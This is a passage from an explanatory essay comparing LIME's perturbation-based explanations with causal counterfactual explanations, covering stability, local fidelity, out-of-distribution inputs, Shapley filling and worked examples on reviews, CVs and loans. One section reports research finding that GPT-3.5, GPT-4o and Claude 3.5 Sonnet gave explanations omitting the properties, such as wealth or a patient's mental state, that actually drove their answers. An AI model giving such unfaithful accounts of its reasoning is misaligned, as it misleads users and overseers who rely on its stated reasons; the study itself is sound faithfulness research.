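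The two results are compatible, since stability depends on both the width and the number of perturbations. The effect of a given width also depends on how distance is measured. At a width of 0.25, the cosine distance used for text gives a perturbation with half its words missing a weight of 0.50. With Euclidean distance between masks, a perturbation with a single part missing would get a weight of 0.0003.

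How similar two runs of LIME appear also depends on the measure used. If one run gives three columns the weights 10, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next gives 10, 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine similarity is 0.9999, because the large weight dominates it. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the weights, is 0.5. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses rank correlation to compare repeated runs of LIME on images, so its scores can't be compared with those of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos.

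Some of the disagreement is about what "instability" means. In their survey, Knab and colleagues count any large change in the explanation after a repeated run, a small change to the input or a change to the underlying model. Explanations can be stable across repeated runs but much less so across similar inputs. On the Digits dataset, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured a similarity of 0.980 between runs on the same input, but only 0.654 between the explanations of an input and its two nearest neighbours. A low score for neighbours is not always a fault, because f may behave differently on them. It may also come from bin boundaries, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* suggests as a cause of the instability that earlier researchers reported.

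### A surrogate that fits badly

Local fidelity is a separate matter. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured it as R² on the perturbations. They compared the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which starts as an ordinary decision tree and then replaces its hard yes-or-no splits with gradual ones that further training can adjust. These are their results for five of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Stability, linear | Fidelity, linear | Stability, neural tree | Fidelity, neural tree |
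|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Iris | 0.994 | 0.554 | 0.943 | 0.860 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave nearly the same weights every time but reproduced less than a third of the variation in the network's outputs. An ordinary decision tree reached a fidelity of 0.890, so most of the gain over the linear surrogate came simply from allowing splits. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate was the best of the three. How well a linear surrogate works depends on the model and the data.

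Stability and fidelity are independent because they concern different errors. A linear surrogate has few numbers to estimate, and with thousands of perturbations the random differences between samples nearly cancel out, so each run finds almost the same best line even if that line fits badly. The convergence theorem requires f to be bounded but not close to linear, so it also allows a stable surrogate to fit badly. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy use in buildings, wrongly takes a stability close to 1 as a sign that the surrogate is a good linear approximation, and the California Housing result is a direct counterexample.

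Bouyahia and Kalogeratos defend the lower stability of their method by arguing that variation between runs can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who runs the method several times and can recognise the best result. A user who runs it once on Digits gets one of several different explanations.

*Explaining the Explainer* shows that the surrogate's error generally stays above zero however many perturbations LIME samples. With binned columns this happens even for a linear f, because f changes within a bin while the surrogate stays constant there.

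### A neighbourhood that is not local

A surrogate can also approximate f well over a region too large for the fit to be informative about one input. With the default width for tables, a perturbation that falls outside the applicant's bin in every column still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a perfect match. This is true for any number of columns, because the default width grows with their number. A typical perturbation differs from the applicant in three-quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51. The kernel therefore does little to concentrate the fit near the applicant.

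Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that the default width can't be regarded as truly local. They measured the surrogate's error as the root mean squared difference between its predicted probabilities and those of f, using 50,000 synthetic points around each input, at six widths on five datasets. For a neural network on the Wine dataset, LIME's error rose from 0.064 at a width of 0.1 to 0.499 at the default and 0.811 at a width of 4. But for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on data about liver patients, the error peaked at 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and fell to 0.025 at the default.

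LIME's error of 0.811 is worse than a trivial guess, since a surrogate that always gave a probability of 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5. The scoring region grows with the width, and at large widths it probably extends well beyond the points that LIME samples. A low error at very small widths doesn't mean that the weights are informative, because f may hardly change there, and then even a constant surrogate has a small error.

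The same experiment helps separate the effect of local sampling from that of the surrogate's shape. LEMON, a 2023 variant of LIME, keeps a linear surrogate but draws its perturbations from a ball around the input. For the network on Wine, at the default width, this reduced the error from 0.499 to 0.273. The method of Shrestha and colleagues also samples from a ball but fits a surrogate made of connected linear pieces, which reduced the error to 0.202. In this case, most of the improvement came with the change in sampling.

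Adjusting the kernel width can't make the fit local for images. LIME hides about half the patches in nearly every perturbation, so there are no near-copies of the photograph for the kernel to weight heavily. Text does produce near-copies, since for a review with 50 distinct words, about one perturbation in ten removes at most five words, or about 500 of the default 5,000.

### Inputs that the model never met

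Most perturbations are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike anything in the training data. A perturbed review might read "Excellent lobster decor waiter", and a perturbed photograph might have half the scene replaced by flat patches of colour. Training pushes a model towards sensible outputs on ordinary reviews and photographs, but does little or nothing to constrain its outputs on perturbed ones.

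Tables have the same problem, though it is harder to see. LIME picks a bin for each column independently, so any correlation between columns disappears from the perturbations. With four bins for age and four for work experience, one perturbation in 16 combines the youngest quarter of applicants with the most experienced quarter. The training data may contain no such person, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

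The weight of a word therefore reflects both how f uses the word in a normal text and how f reacts to a text with missing words. If f returns a low rating for any ungrammatical text, words that are needed for grammar may get positive weights even though they express no opinion. LIME can also miss how a model behaves on real texts, because the model can behave differently when words are missing.

How serious this is depends on f. For a classifier that only counts words, a fragment is just a shorter text, and the same rule determines its output. There is less reason to expect this of a model that uses word order and grammar. Replacing deleted words with plausible alternatives produces more natural texts, but the weight then compares the original word with its alternatives rather than with its absence.

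### What careful use can repair

LIME's defenders can reply that much of this criticism concerns careless use, and they are right about some of the faults. Using four times as many perturbations cuts run-to-run variation by about half, but takes four times as much computation. Reporting R² lets readers see when no linear summary fits, as on California Housing. Repeating the explanation at several widths shows which weights change sign with the width. A weight that stays clearly positive across all reasonable widths deserves more confidence than one that is positive only at the default.

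These checks can't establish which width is correct. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that in real applications nobody knows the true local importance of a column, so the width can't be tuned to match it. A high R² doesn't identify the correct width either, because each width defines a different region, and a good fit in one region doesn't show that it is the relevant one.

The checks also don't address the out-of-distribution problem. More perturbations produce more fragments, and R² measures how well the surrogate imitates f on those fragments. Even if R² were 1 and every run gave identical weights, LIME would only describe how f responds to reviews with missing words. Someone who wants to know how f would have rated the same dinner with a friendly waiter has to run f on a complete review describing that dinner.

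## How does an explanation by changing a property work?

An explanation by changing a property is the difference between f's outputs on two complete texts, the original and a version in which the property has another value. Obtaining the second text is the hard part.

### The lobster review with one thing changed

Abraham and colleagues give eight edited versions of their toy review, which people rated 4 stars. Each version changes one property or leaves it unmentioned:

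| Property | Change | People's rating | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | good to bad | 2 | −2 |
| Food | good to unmentioned | 3 | −1 |
| Ambiance | good to bad | 3 | −1 |
| Ambiance | good to unmentioned | 3 | −1 |
| Service | bad to good | 5 | +1 |
| Service | bad to unmentioned | 5 | +1 |
| Noise | unmentioned to good | 4 | 0 |
| Noise | unmentioned to bad | 3 | −1 |

The effect is the new rating minus the old one, so for bad food it is 2 − 4 = −2.

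These are effects on people's ratings. To explain a model, we do the same subtraction on its outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f returns 3.9 for the original, 2.0 for the version with terrible lobster and 3.8 for the version with a friendly waiter. Bad food then has an effect of −1.9 on f, similar to its effect on people, but good service has an effect of −0.1.

Each effect is for a specific change in a property's value, so food has two effects in the table. Leaving the food unmentioned changes what the guest wrote but not what the guest ate. Because each effect compares the original review with a different one, the effects don't add up to the rating, whereas Shapley values and their intercept add up to f(x).

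### The two formulas

The individual effect of changing a property C from c to c′ is

ICaCE_f(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

In words, this is the expected output of f when we set C to c′ and keep the circumstances of this case, minus the output of f for the actual text. For the friendly waiter, the symbols mean the following:

- x is the actual review.
- C is the service, c is "negative" and c′ is "positive".
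- do(C = c′) is the intervention that makes the service positive.
- U = u means keeping everything else about this guest and this evening that the intervention doesn't affect.
- X is the review that would result, and E is the average over the possible versions of it.

The average is needed because one dinner can lead to more than one text. A guest who liked the waiter might write "friendly waiter" or "charming service", and f might give them different outputs. In practice there is usually only one changed text, x̃, so the estimate is f(x̃) − f(x). If f is a classifier, its output is a list of probabilities, and the effect is a list of the changes in those probabilities. For example, a change from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5) is an effect of (+0.3, −0.3).

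The average effect leaves out the circumstances of the single case:

CaCE_f(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

This is the average output of f if every restaurant had good service, minus the average output if every restaurant had bad service. The "do" removes confounding, which could arise, for instance, if restaurants with better waiters also have better kitchens.

Averaging f(x̃) − f(x) over many pairs of texts gives an estimate of the average effect, but positive and negative effects may cancel. If a friendly waiter raises f's output by one star for half the reviews and lowers it by one star for the other half, the average effect is zero even though every prediction depends on the service. Toker and colleagues use the absolute values of the individual effects, which can't cancel, to measure how sensitive a model is to a property.

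### Three steps for one applicant

Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The first is to fix the background, meaning the noise and anything else the equations leave out. The second is to change the property, and the third is to recompute everything that depends on it.

Toker and colleagues' invented equations for CVs include

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

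rounded and kept between 0 and 3. Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and race has codes from 0 to 3. Take a white woman (race 2) aged 33 to 44 (age 1), with noise of 0.2 for education, 0.5 for experience and 0 for certificates. We keep these three numbers, change gender from 0 to 1, and recompute:

| | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, rounds to 1 (bachelor's) | 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, rounds to 2 (master's) |
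| Experience | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.3, rounds to 1 (6–10 years) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.6, rounds to 2 (11–25 years) |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (1 + 1) = 0.3, rounds to 0 (no) | 0.15 × (2 + 2) = 0.6, rounds to 1 (yes) |

Age and race stay the same because gender doesn't influence them. The two remaining properties, socioeconomic status and volunteering, depend on education, but with average noise their values also stay the same here.

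The new values still have to be turned into a text. In Toker and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-4o writes each CV from the applicant's properties, a narrative template and a persona, which is an invented set of motivations and skills. The template and the persona belong to the background, so they stay the same in the counterfactual CV. GPT-4o also has to generate the text without randomness. Otherwise, Toker and colleagues report, it often produces an entirely new story, and f's output might change because of the story instead of the gender.

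They can hold the background exactly fixed because their program drew and recorded the noise. For a real CV, someone would have to infer the noise, and the CV may not contain enough information to determine it. In the example, a bachelor's degree shows only that 1.2 plus the noise rounds to 1, so the noise lies between −0.7 and 0.3. As a man, the applicant would have a bachelor's degree if the noise is below −0.1 and a master's degree if it is above. Even someone who knew the equation could only give probabilities for the two degrees.

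### Total and direct effects

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that f gives this applicant a 0.30 probability of "recommended" and gives 0.55 for the man with the master's degree, the longer experience and the certificates. The total effect of gender is therefore +0.25. For a man with exactly her qualifications, f returns 0.32, so the direct effect is +0.02.

The direct effect, which is small here, shows whether f treats equally qualified men and women differently. The total effect describes how this applicant would have fared as a man, with the better education he would have had according to the equations. It can be large even if f ignores every mention of gender, because f may use the applicant's degree.

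The remaining 0.23 is the indirect effect, which passes through education and its consequences. Calculating it requires imagining a male applicant with the education he would have had as a woman. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) notes that a variable can take two values at once, as gender does here, only in a counterfactual scenario. The paper treats the direct effect as bias and the indirect effect as the unbiased part. That choice would be contestable for the CVs, since someone may object to the unequal access to education itself.

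The split also depends on the order of the changes. If f returned 0.45 for a woman with the man's qualifications, improving the qualifications first would add 0.15 and changing the gender afterwards would add 0.10. The total is still 0.25, but gender accounts for 0.10 of it instead of 0.02, because the better qualifications raise f's output more for a man than for a woman.

A difference between men and women in a dataset can also include a part that gender does not cause, which *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls spurious. In the paper's artificial census, a hidden variable influences both sex and age, so the men and women differ in age even though neither sex nor age causes the other. Simply comparing their salaries can mix the spurious part with the direct and indirect effects.

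### Ways to obtain the changed input

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) describes the lack of true counterfactual texts as a version of the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every method uses a substitute for the missing text, or an estimate of what f would return for it.

**Human editing.** Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them with one property changed, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and five rated each text. This method assumes that the editor writes what the guest would have written if that property had been different. But an editor will probably only replace "rude" with "friendly", while a guest who liked the waiter might also have praised the decor more warmly.

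**Editing by a language model.** This takes less work, but it relies on the language model to identify what else should change. Toker and colleagues tried four instructions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. One is to make a single change "while keeping all other aspects unchanged", which for gender leads to the direct effect. Another lists the confounders that must stay fixed and the mediators that may need adjusting, which leads towards the total effect. A third is labelled "Fix All" but allows adjustments to linked properties. None of the four includes the invented equations, so Gemini has to infer from general knowledge how a man's education would differ, and there is no particular reason for its answer to match the one the equations give.

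**Matching.** One can look for an existing review instead of writing a new one. It should come from another guest who had a friendly waiter, and it should match the original review on food, ambiance and noise. Toker and colleagues average over the three closest matches, measuring closeness by comparing either the property values predicted by a classifier or the texts' embeddings. Matching takes little work, and f receives only ordinary texts. It assumes that the matched reviews don't differ in anything else that affects f's output, such as length or tone. Matching on every other property also holds the mediators fixed, so for gender in the CVs it estimates something closer to the direct effect than to the total effect.

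Wu and colleagues train a second network, called a proxy, to predict how f would respond to a change. The proxy learns to reproduce f's outputs for the original reviews. It also learns to predict f's output for an edited review from the original review and a marker for the change, such as "service becomes positive". They trained one version on 19,684 pairs with human edits and another on 74,574 pairs that they made by matching. After training, the proxy needs only the original review and a marker.

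A variant replaces the marker with an operation inside the proxy. It takes the internal values reserved for service from any review with good service and copies them in. This forces the proxy to store its information about service in those values. Both variants assume that the training pairs are good substitutes for true counterfactuals and that the proxy has learned how f behaves on new reviews. Where the two networks differ, the explanation describes the proxy rather than f. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of f, since its predictions are about as good as f's.

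A much simpler proxy, which Abraham and colleagues call the S-Learner, uses logistic regression to predict f's output from the values of the four properties. One then changes one value and takes the difference between the regression's two predictions. Like LIME, it fits a simple surrogate to f, but it uses properties of real reviews as inputs instead of masks. It can't account for anything in the text that the four properties leave out.

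Researchers with access to f's internals can erase a property from f's representation of a text without changing the text itself. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes how to find a property in that representation. Researchers collect the internal activations for examples with and without the property, train a linear classifier to separate them, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. LEACE, the erasure method that Toker and colleagues test, removes all the information about a property that a linear classifier could use. The property's estimated effect is the difference between f's outputs before and after the erasure.

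Erasure assumes that f uses only such linear information about the property, and that erasing a property has the same effect as the property being absent. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to patients' descriptions of their symptoms, where a symptom such as a headache can be absent. But erasing gender from the representation of a woman's CV doesn't produce the representation of a man's CV. CausaLM, one of the methods that Abraham and colleagues compare, retrains the language model to remove information about a property while preserving information about chosen confounders.

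*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers of celebrity portraits by combining a causal model of the properties with an image generator. The generator turns the properties, plus everything else that varies between pictures, into an image. Earlier researchers built such generators from generative adversarial networks or diffusion models, which both produce realistic pictures. The generator must change only what the property requires. If adding a smile also makes the face look younger, the explanation will wrongly attribute the effect of the younger face on f's output to the smile.

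Bjøru and colleagues report a probability instead of a difference in outputs. The probability of sufficiency for a smile is

P(ŷ = 1 after do(smile = 1) | ŷ = 0, smile = 0),

where ŷ is the classifier's answer. It is the chance that the classifier would have answered yes if the person had smiled, given that the person didn't smile and the classifier answered no. If the structural equations are only partly known, the framework gives a range for this probability.

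### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Matton and colleagues, who ran the test with the two applicants for a nursing job, combine these ideas to check the reasons language models give for their answers. They studied GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier.

The method starts with a multiple-choice question. The researchers use GPT-4o to list the properties in the question and their possible values, such as the applicants' ages and genders. GPT-4o then rewrites the question with one property changed, either by swapping its values between two people or by removing it. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.

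The effect of a property is the distance between the distribution of answers to the changed question, P′, and the distribution for the original, P:

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

The sum over the possible answers y is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the nursing example, the share choosing the 54-year-old rose from 26% to 70% when the genders were swapped. The raw percentages give 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whom the change helped. If a property has several alternative values, Matton and colleagues average over them.

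They fit one statistical model to all the questions because 50 answers give noisy estimates. They assume that properties in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size, though possibly in different directions.

They then count how often the model's explanations give each property as a reason, and calculate the correlation between these rates and the effects. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the mention rates rise in exact proportion to the effects. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals:

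| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias questions | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical questions | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The social bias questions come from BBQ, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous questions about two people. The version used here includes weak evidence that a model could use as an excuse for a biased choice. The medical questions describe patients and come from MedQA, a collection of licensing exam questions. The researchers only removed information from these, because it is hard to say what a slightly different test result should change. With 30 questions of each kind, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain.

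One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that mentioning social identity contributed to the models' refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, while the explanations cited only the question's ambiguity.

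One medical question was about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Explanations can score high even when they rarely mention an important property. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 and its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time. The men's tasks had a larger effect and appeared in every explanation, which was enough for a high correlation because the question had only three properties.

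These are direct effects, because the rewriting is meant to keep everything else the same. Matton and colleagues assume that each property can change without the others, and they acknowledge that the method sometimes fails when properties are correlated. For example, if a first name still reveals a person's gender after GPT-4o has removed the word "woman", the estimated effect of gender may be too small. The researchers found that GPT-4o generally rewrote the text well but made some mistakes.

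### Chains of changes

Changing one property at a time shows how much each one matters but not how a model connects them. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to map these connections for a whole task, such as diagnosing a disease from a patient's description. The language model under study proposes the properties and labels each text with them. It then rewrites the text to strengthen or weaken the link between one property and one diagnosis. The method keeps a rewrite only if the target property changed as intended and at most one or two others changed with it. Each new rewrite starts from the last accepted text, so a chain can reach combinations of properties that are missing from the original data. A causal discovery algorithm then uses all the labelled texts to draw a graph with arrows between the properties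 and the prediction.

There is no true graph to compare the result with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test whether the properties with arrows into the prediction predict it better than other sets of properties do. Across three models and three tasks, they beat the average alternative by 2 to 8 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the arrows, since a property that is merely correlated with a cause can also predict well. The same language model also proposes the properties, labels the texts, rewrites them and judges the rewrites, so its errors can affect every step. For now, the graphs are better used as hypotheses about a model, and someone could test these hypotheses by changing the properties directly.

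## Is LIME already causal, and where does it disagree with causal explanations?

LIME deletes a word from a review, runs f on the rest and records the output. This is an intervention, because LIME sets the input to a chosen value instead of using reviews that happen to lack the word. LIME is therefore causal in at least one sense. Its disagreements with explanations that change a property must come from what each method sets, what it replaces the old value with, and what else it allows to change.

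### Perturbations as experiments

The image version of LIME resembles a randomised trial in which every patch is a separate treatment. A separate fair coin toss determines whether each patch stays visible, so no common cause can link a patch's visibility to f's output. With a very wide kernel, a patch's weight is the average output when it is visible minus the average output when it is hidden, which is how a trial estimates the effect of a treatment.

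The text version isolates each word's effect a little less well. LIME first picks how many words to delete, so a copy that keeps "rude" tends to keep more of the other words too. The regression can separate the contribution of "rude" from theirs only as far as a linear model fits.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the causal reading of LIME precise. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. The simple model is an exact abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. If the results only roughly agree, the abstraction is approximate. Scoring the agreement requires choosing a measure of similarity, a set of interventions with their probabilities, and a way to combine the individual scores.

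For LIME, f is the detailed model and the surrogate g is the simple one. Geiger and colleagues reduce each to two variables, an input that causes an output, and count running a model on an input as an intervention on the first variable. They then define LIME's fidelity at x as

(1/|Δ_x|) × Σ distance(f(y), g(y)),

where the sum runs over the inputs y in Δ_x, a set of inputs near x. Since this is an average distance, a lower value means a better surrogate. The real LIME weights the terms by the kernel and gives the surrogate a mask in place of y. The general definition has room for both changes, because one can choose the probabilities of the interventions and the translation between the two models. A surrogate with a small error is thus an approximate causal abstraction of f near x.

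Geiger and colleagues think LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output, because the surrogate has no connection to the computation inside f. Two models with the same behaviour receive the same explanation even if they arrive at their outputs differently. Supporters of LIME present this as an advantage, since it makes the method model-agnostic.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of how to test a network's internal structure. A network takes four shapes, each a circle, a square or a triangle, and should output "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A simple algorithm for this task compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. There are only 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so 81 runs are enough to check whether the network and the algorithm always agree, but not whether the network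 ever compares the first pair internally. To test that, Geiger and colleagues run the network on one input while setting some of its internal neurons to the values they would have on another input. If those neurons hold the result of the first comparison, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. For each of the two comparisons, there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of inputs to check. LIME's perturbations correspond only to the original 81 runs.

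The objection is right, but it applies equally to explanations that change a property. The review with the friendly waiter is also an ordinary input to f, and the explanation uses only the output. Geiger and colleagues themselves class the effects of real-world concepts with LIME, as behavioural evaluations. Two models with identical behaviour would get identical explanations from either kind of method.

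### May one set the inputs independently?

For tabular data, LIME samples each column independently, so its perturbations include very young applicants with very long careers. In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) argue that existing methods rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as the independence of features, and that surrogate-based methods capture correlations between a model's inputs and outputs instead of causal relations. Changing one of a person's attributes often changes others, so an explanation that varies only one may describe a change that could not happen.

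Karimi (2026), in *Position*, claims more broadly that researchers in the field keep disagreeing about explanations because they neglect the causal model that governs the system in question. On this account, that model is the ground truth many of them believe to be missing.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the best argument on the other side in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They write about SHAP, but the argument also applies to LIME. They distinguish an applicant's true features from the program's inputs. The applicant's true age normally matches the number in the age column, but anyone who can run the program can change that number and leave the other inputs alone. The program computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs cause the output. Nobody needs to know how age and savings are related in the world to learn what the program does with the age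 column.

Their example has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data, with both values equally common. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), f returns 1, which is 0.5 above its average, and Shapley values divide this difference between the two inputs. One way to compute them fills in missing inputs with values that tend to accompany the known ones. Under this conditional filling, if x₂ is 1 then x₁ must be 1 too, so adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Adding x₂ second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, even though f never uses it. Independent filling draws the missing inputs regardless of the known ones, and it gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

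Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent filling is correct in principle. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling in their software only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this definition was wrong, so attempts to approximate it more closely make SHAP worse. LIME also passes this test, since its perturbations give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.

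The experiments in the same paper add less than they seem to. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In 1,000 runs on smartphone sensor data, they trained a model to predict one randomly chosen feature from three others, then compared the two kinds of Shapley value with the true contributions. Independent filling did better, but for a linear model it gives that product by definition, apart from sampling error. The experiment therefore presupposes the answer to the disputed question, though the argument about the ignored input doesn't depend on the experiment.

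An invented loan example shows what each side gets right. The model f approves everyone with adequate savings and ignores age. Half the applicants are older, and 80% of them have adequate savings, compared with 50% of the younger applicants. We want to know what age contributed to the approval of one older applicant. Either people save more as they get older, or age has no effect on savings and the two are correlated only because the bank's older customers live in a richer district.

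| Measure of the contribution of age | Age raises savings | Only the district links them |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's weight | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, independent filling | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional filling | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Chance of refusal if this applicant had been younger | 0.375 | 0 |

The last row works as follows. Of every 100 older applicants, f approves 80. In the first world, it would have approved only 50 of the 100 if they had been younger. If getting older never makes anyone lose their savings, then 30 of the 80 were approved because of their age, which is 37.5%. In the second world, an approved applicant would have had the same savings if they had been younger, so f would still have approved them.

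The zeros in the first two rows are correct for someone who wants to know what f does with the age column. If the question is instead what would have happened to the applicant, the last row is correct, but it can't be computed from f alone because it depends on which world we live in. Conditional filling serves neither purpose, because it gives a positive value to a column that f ignores and gives the same value in both worlds.

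Karimi's classification supports this division by putting LIME among the methods for finding out how a model turns inputs into outputs. For these methods, the relevant causal model is that of the machine-learning model. Someone who asks how to reverse a loan rejection is asking about a decision, which calls for a counterfactual. However, according to one of Karimi's theorems, the true causal model of the data-generating process is sufficient to answer all these questions. That could hold only if the causal model also included the machine-learning model f. Two banks may receive the same applicants and use different models, and knowing everything about the applicants would not show which columns each bank's model uses.

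The argument for independent inputs justifies only part of how LIME perturbs them. In the intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe, the researcher fixes some inputs and draws the rest jointly from the data, so the rest keep their relations to each other. LIME breaks those relations as well. Take three inputs of 0 or 1, where the second and third are always equal in the data, and let f return 1 only if the first is 1 and the other two differ. On real data f always returns 0, and changing the first input alone never changes that. To explain the input (1, 1, 1), LIME draws the second and third inputs separately, so they differ in half of its perturbations. If all perturbations count equally, the first input gets a weight of 0.5.

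That weight accurately describes f on inputs that nobody will ever submit. Shapley values with independent filling also evaluate f on these combinations, because they fix the second input while drawing a new value for the third. So whether we may set inputs independently is a separate question from whether the average should include the resulting out-of-distribution inputs.

### The sepia photograph

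Intervening on the wrong parts of an input can fail to reveal the reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose a sepia photograph is divided into 72 equal patches and f returns the share of the picture that is sepia. If LIME turns missing patches grey, as in the 2016 paper, each missing patch lowers the output by 1/72. Every patch then gets the same weight, about 0.014, so an explanation limited to ten patches highlights an arbitrary ten.

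By default, the public code replaces a patch with its own average colour. This gives an even less helpful result, because the average colour of a sepia patch is a shade of sepia. The output stays at 1 for every perturbation, so all the weights are zero. In both versions the surrogate reproduces f without error, so checking local fidelity doesn't reveal the problem.

To explain the prediction by a property, here the picture's tone, we convert the whole photograph to ordinary colours and run f again. The output falls from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. LIME's list of parts had no entry for tone, though its weights for the patches were not false.

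Someone who suspected the tone could add it to the list, because LIME's definition lets the user decide what the parts are. The tone could even be the only part, with "off" meaning ordinary colours. The surrogate would then fit the outputs for both possible masks exactly, and the tone's weight would be f(original) − f(recoloured) = 1. So with a single part, LIME's weight is the same as the individual effect, apart from the sign. LIME's users and software usually choose patches or words as parts for a practical reason, which is that a program can cut any picture into patches, while a person has to think of the tone.

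### An average against one definite change

With more than one part, LIME averages the effect of each part over many states of the others. An individual effect starts from the actual input and makes one change. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, show how far apart the two can be, using a model with two inputs between 0 and 1:

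f = 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the sum is 0.55 and f returns 1. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 reduces the sum to 0.496 and flips the output to 0. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 reduces the sum to 0.499 and also flips it. These are the scores that several methods give the two inputs:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, missing inputs set to the median | 1.0 | 0.0 |
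| SHAP, missing inputs drawn from the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| WachterCF | 1.0 | 0.975 |

DiCE and WachterCF search for small changes to an example that flip the prediction. DiCE looks for several different changes at once, while WachterCF, based on a method by Wachter and colleagues, looks for one at a time. A feature's score is the share of prediction-flipping copies in which that feature has a new value.

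LIME gives x₂ a small weight because its perturbations cover many values of x₁, and x₂ can affect the output only when x₁ is above about 0.89. The searches start at x₁ = 1, where changing x₂ is enough to change the prediction. Both results are correct, because LIME measures the typical importance of x₂ in the sampled region, while the searches measure its ability to change this particular prediction. Both methods use the same causal graph. Mothilal and colleagues assume that one can change any input without changing the others, so the only arrows lead from the inputs to the output, as in LIME. The disagreement is therefore not about causal relations in the world.

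The two SHAP rows show how the replacement value affects the scores. When the median, 0.5, replaces missing inputs, x₁ = 1 reaches the threshold without x₂ = 1, but x₂ = 1 falls well short without x₁ = 1, so x₁ gets all the credit. When the replacements come from the training data, x₂ is below 0.5 about half the time. The output is then 0 even if x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 1 makes a difference and its score rises to 0.28. A LIME weight depends just as much on the replacement value, but readers usually see only the weight, whereas an explanation such as "service from bad to good" includes the value.

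### Can LIME's top features flip a prediction?

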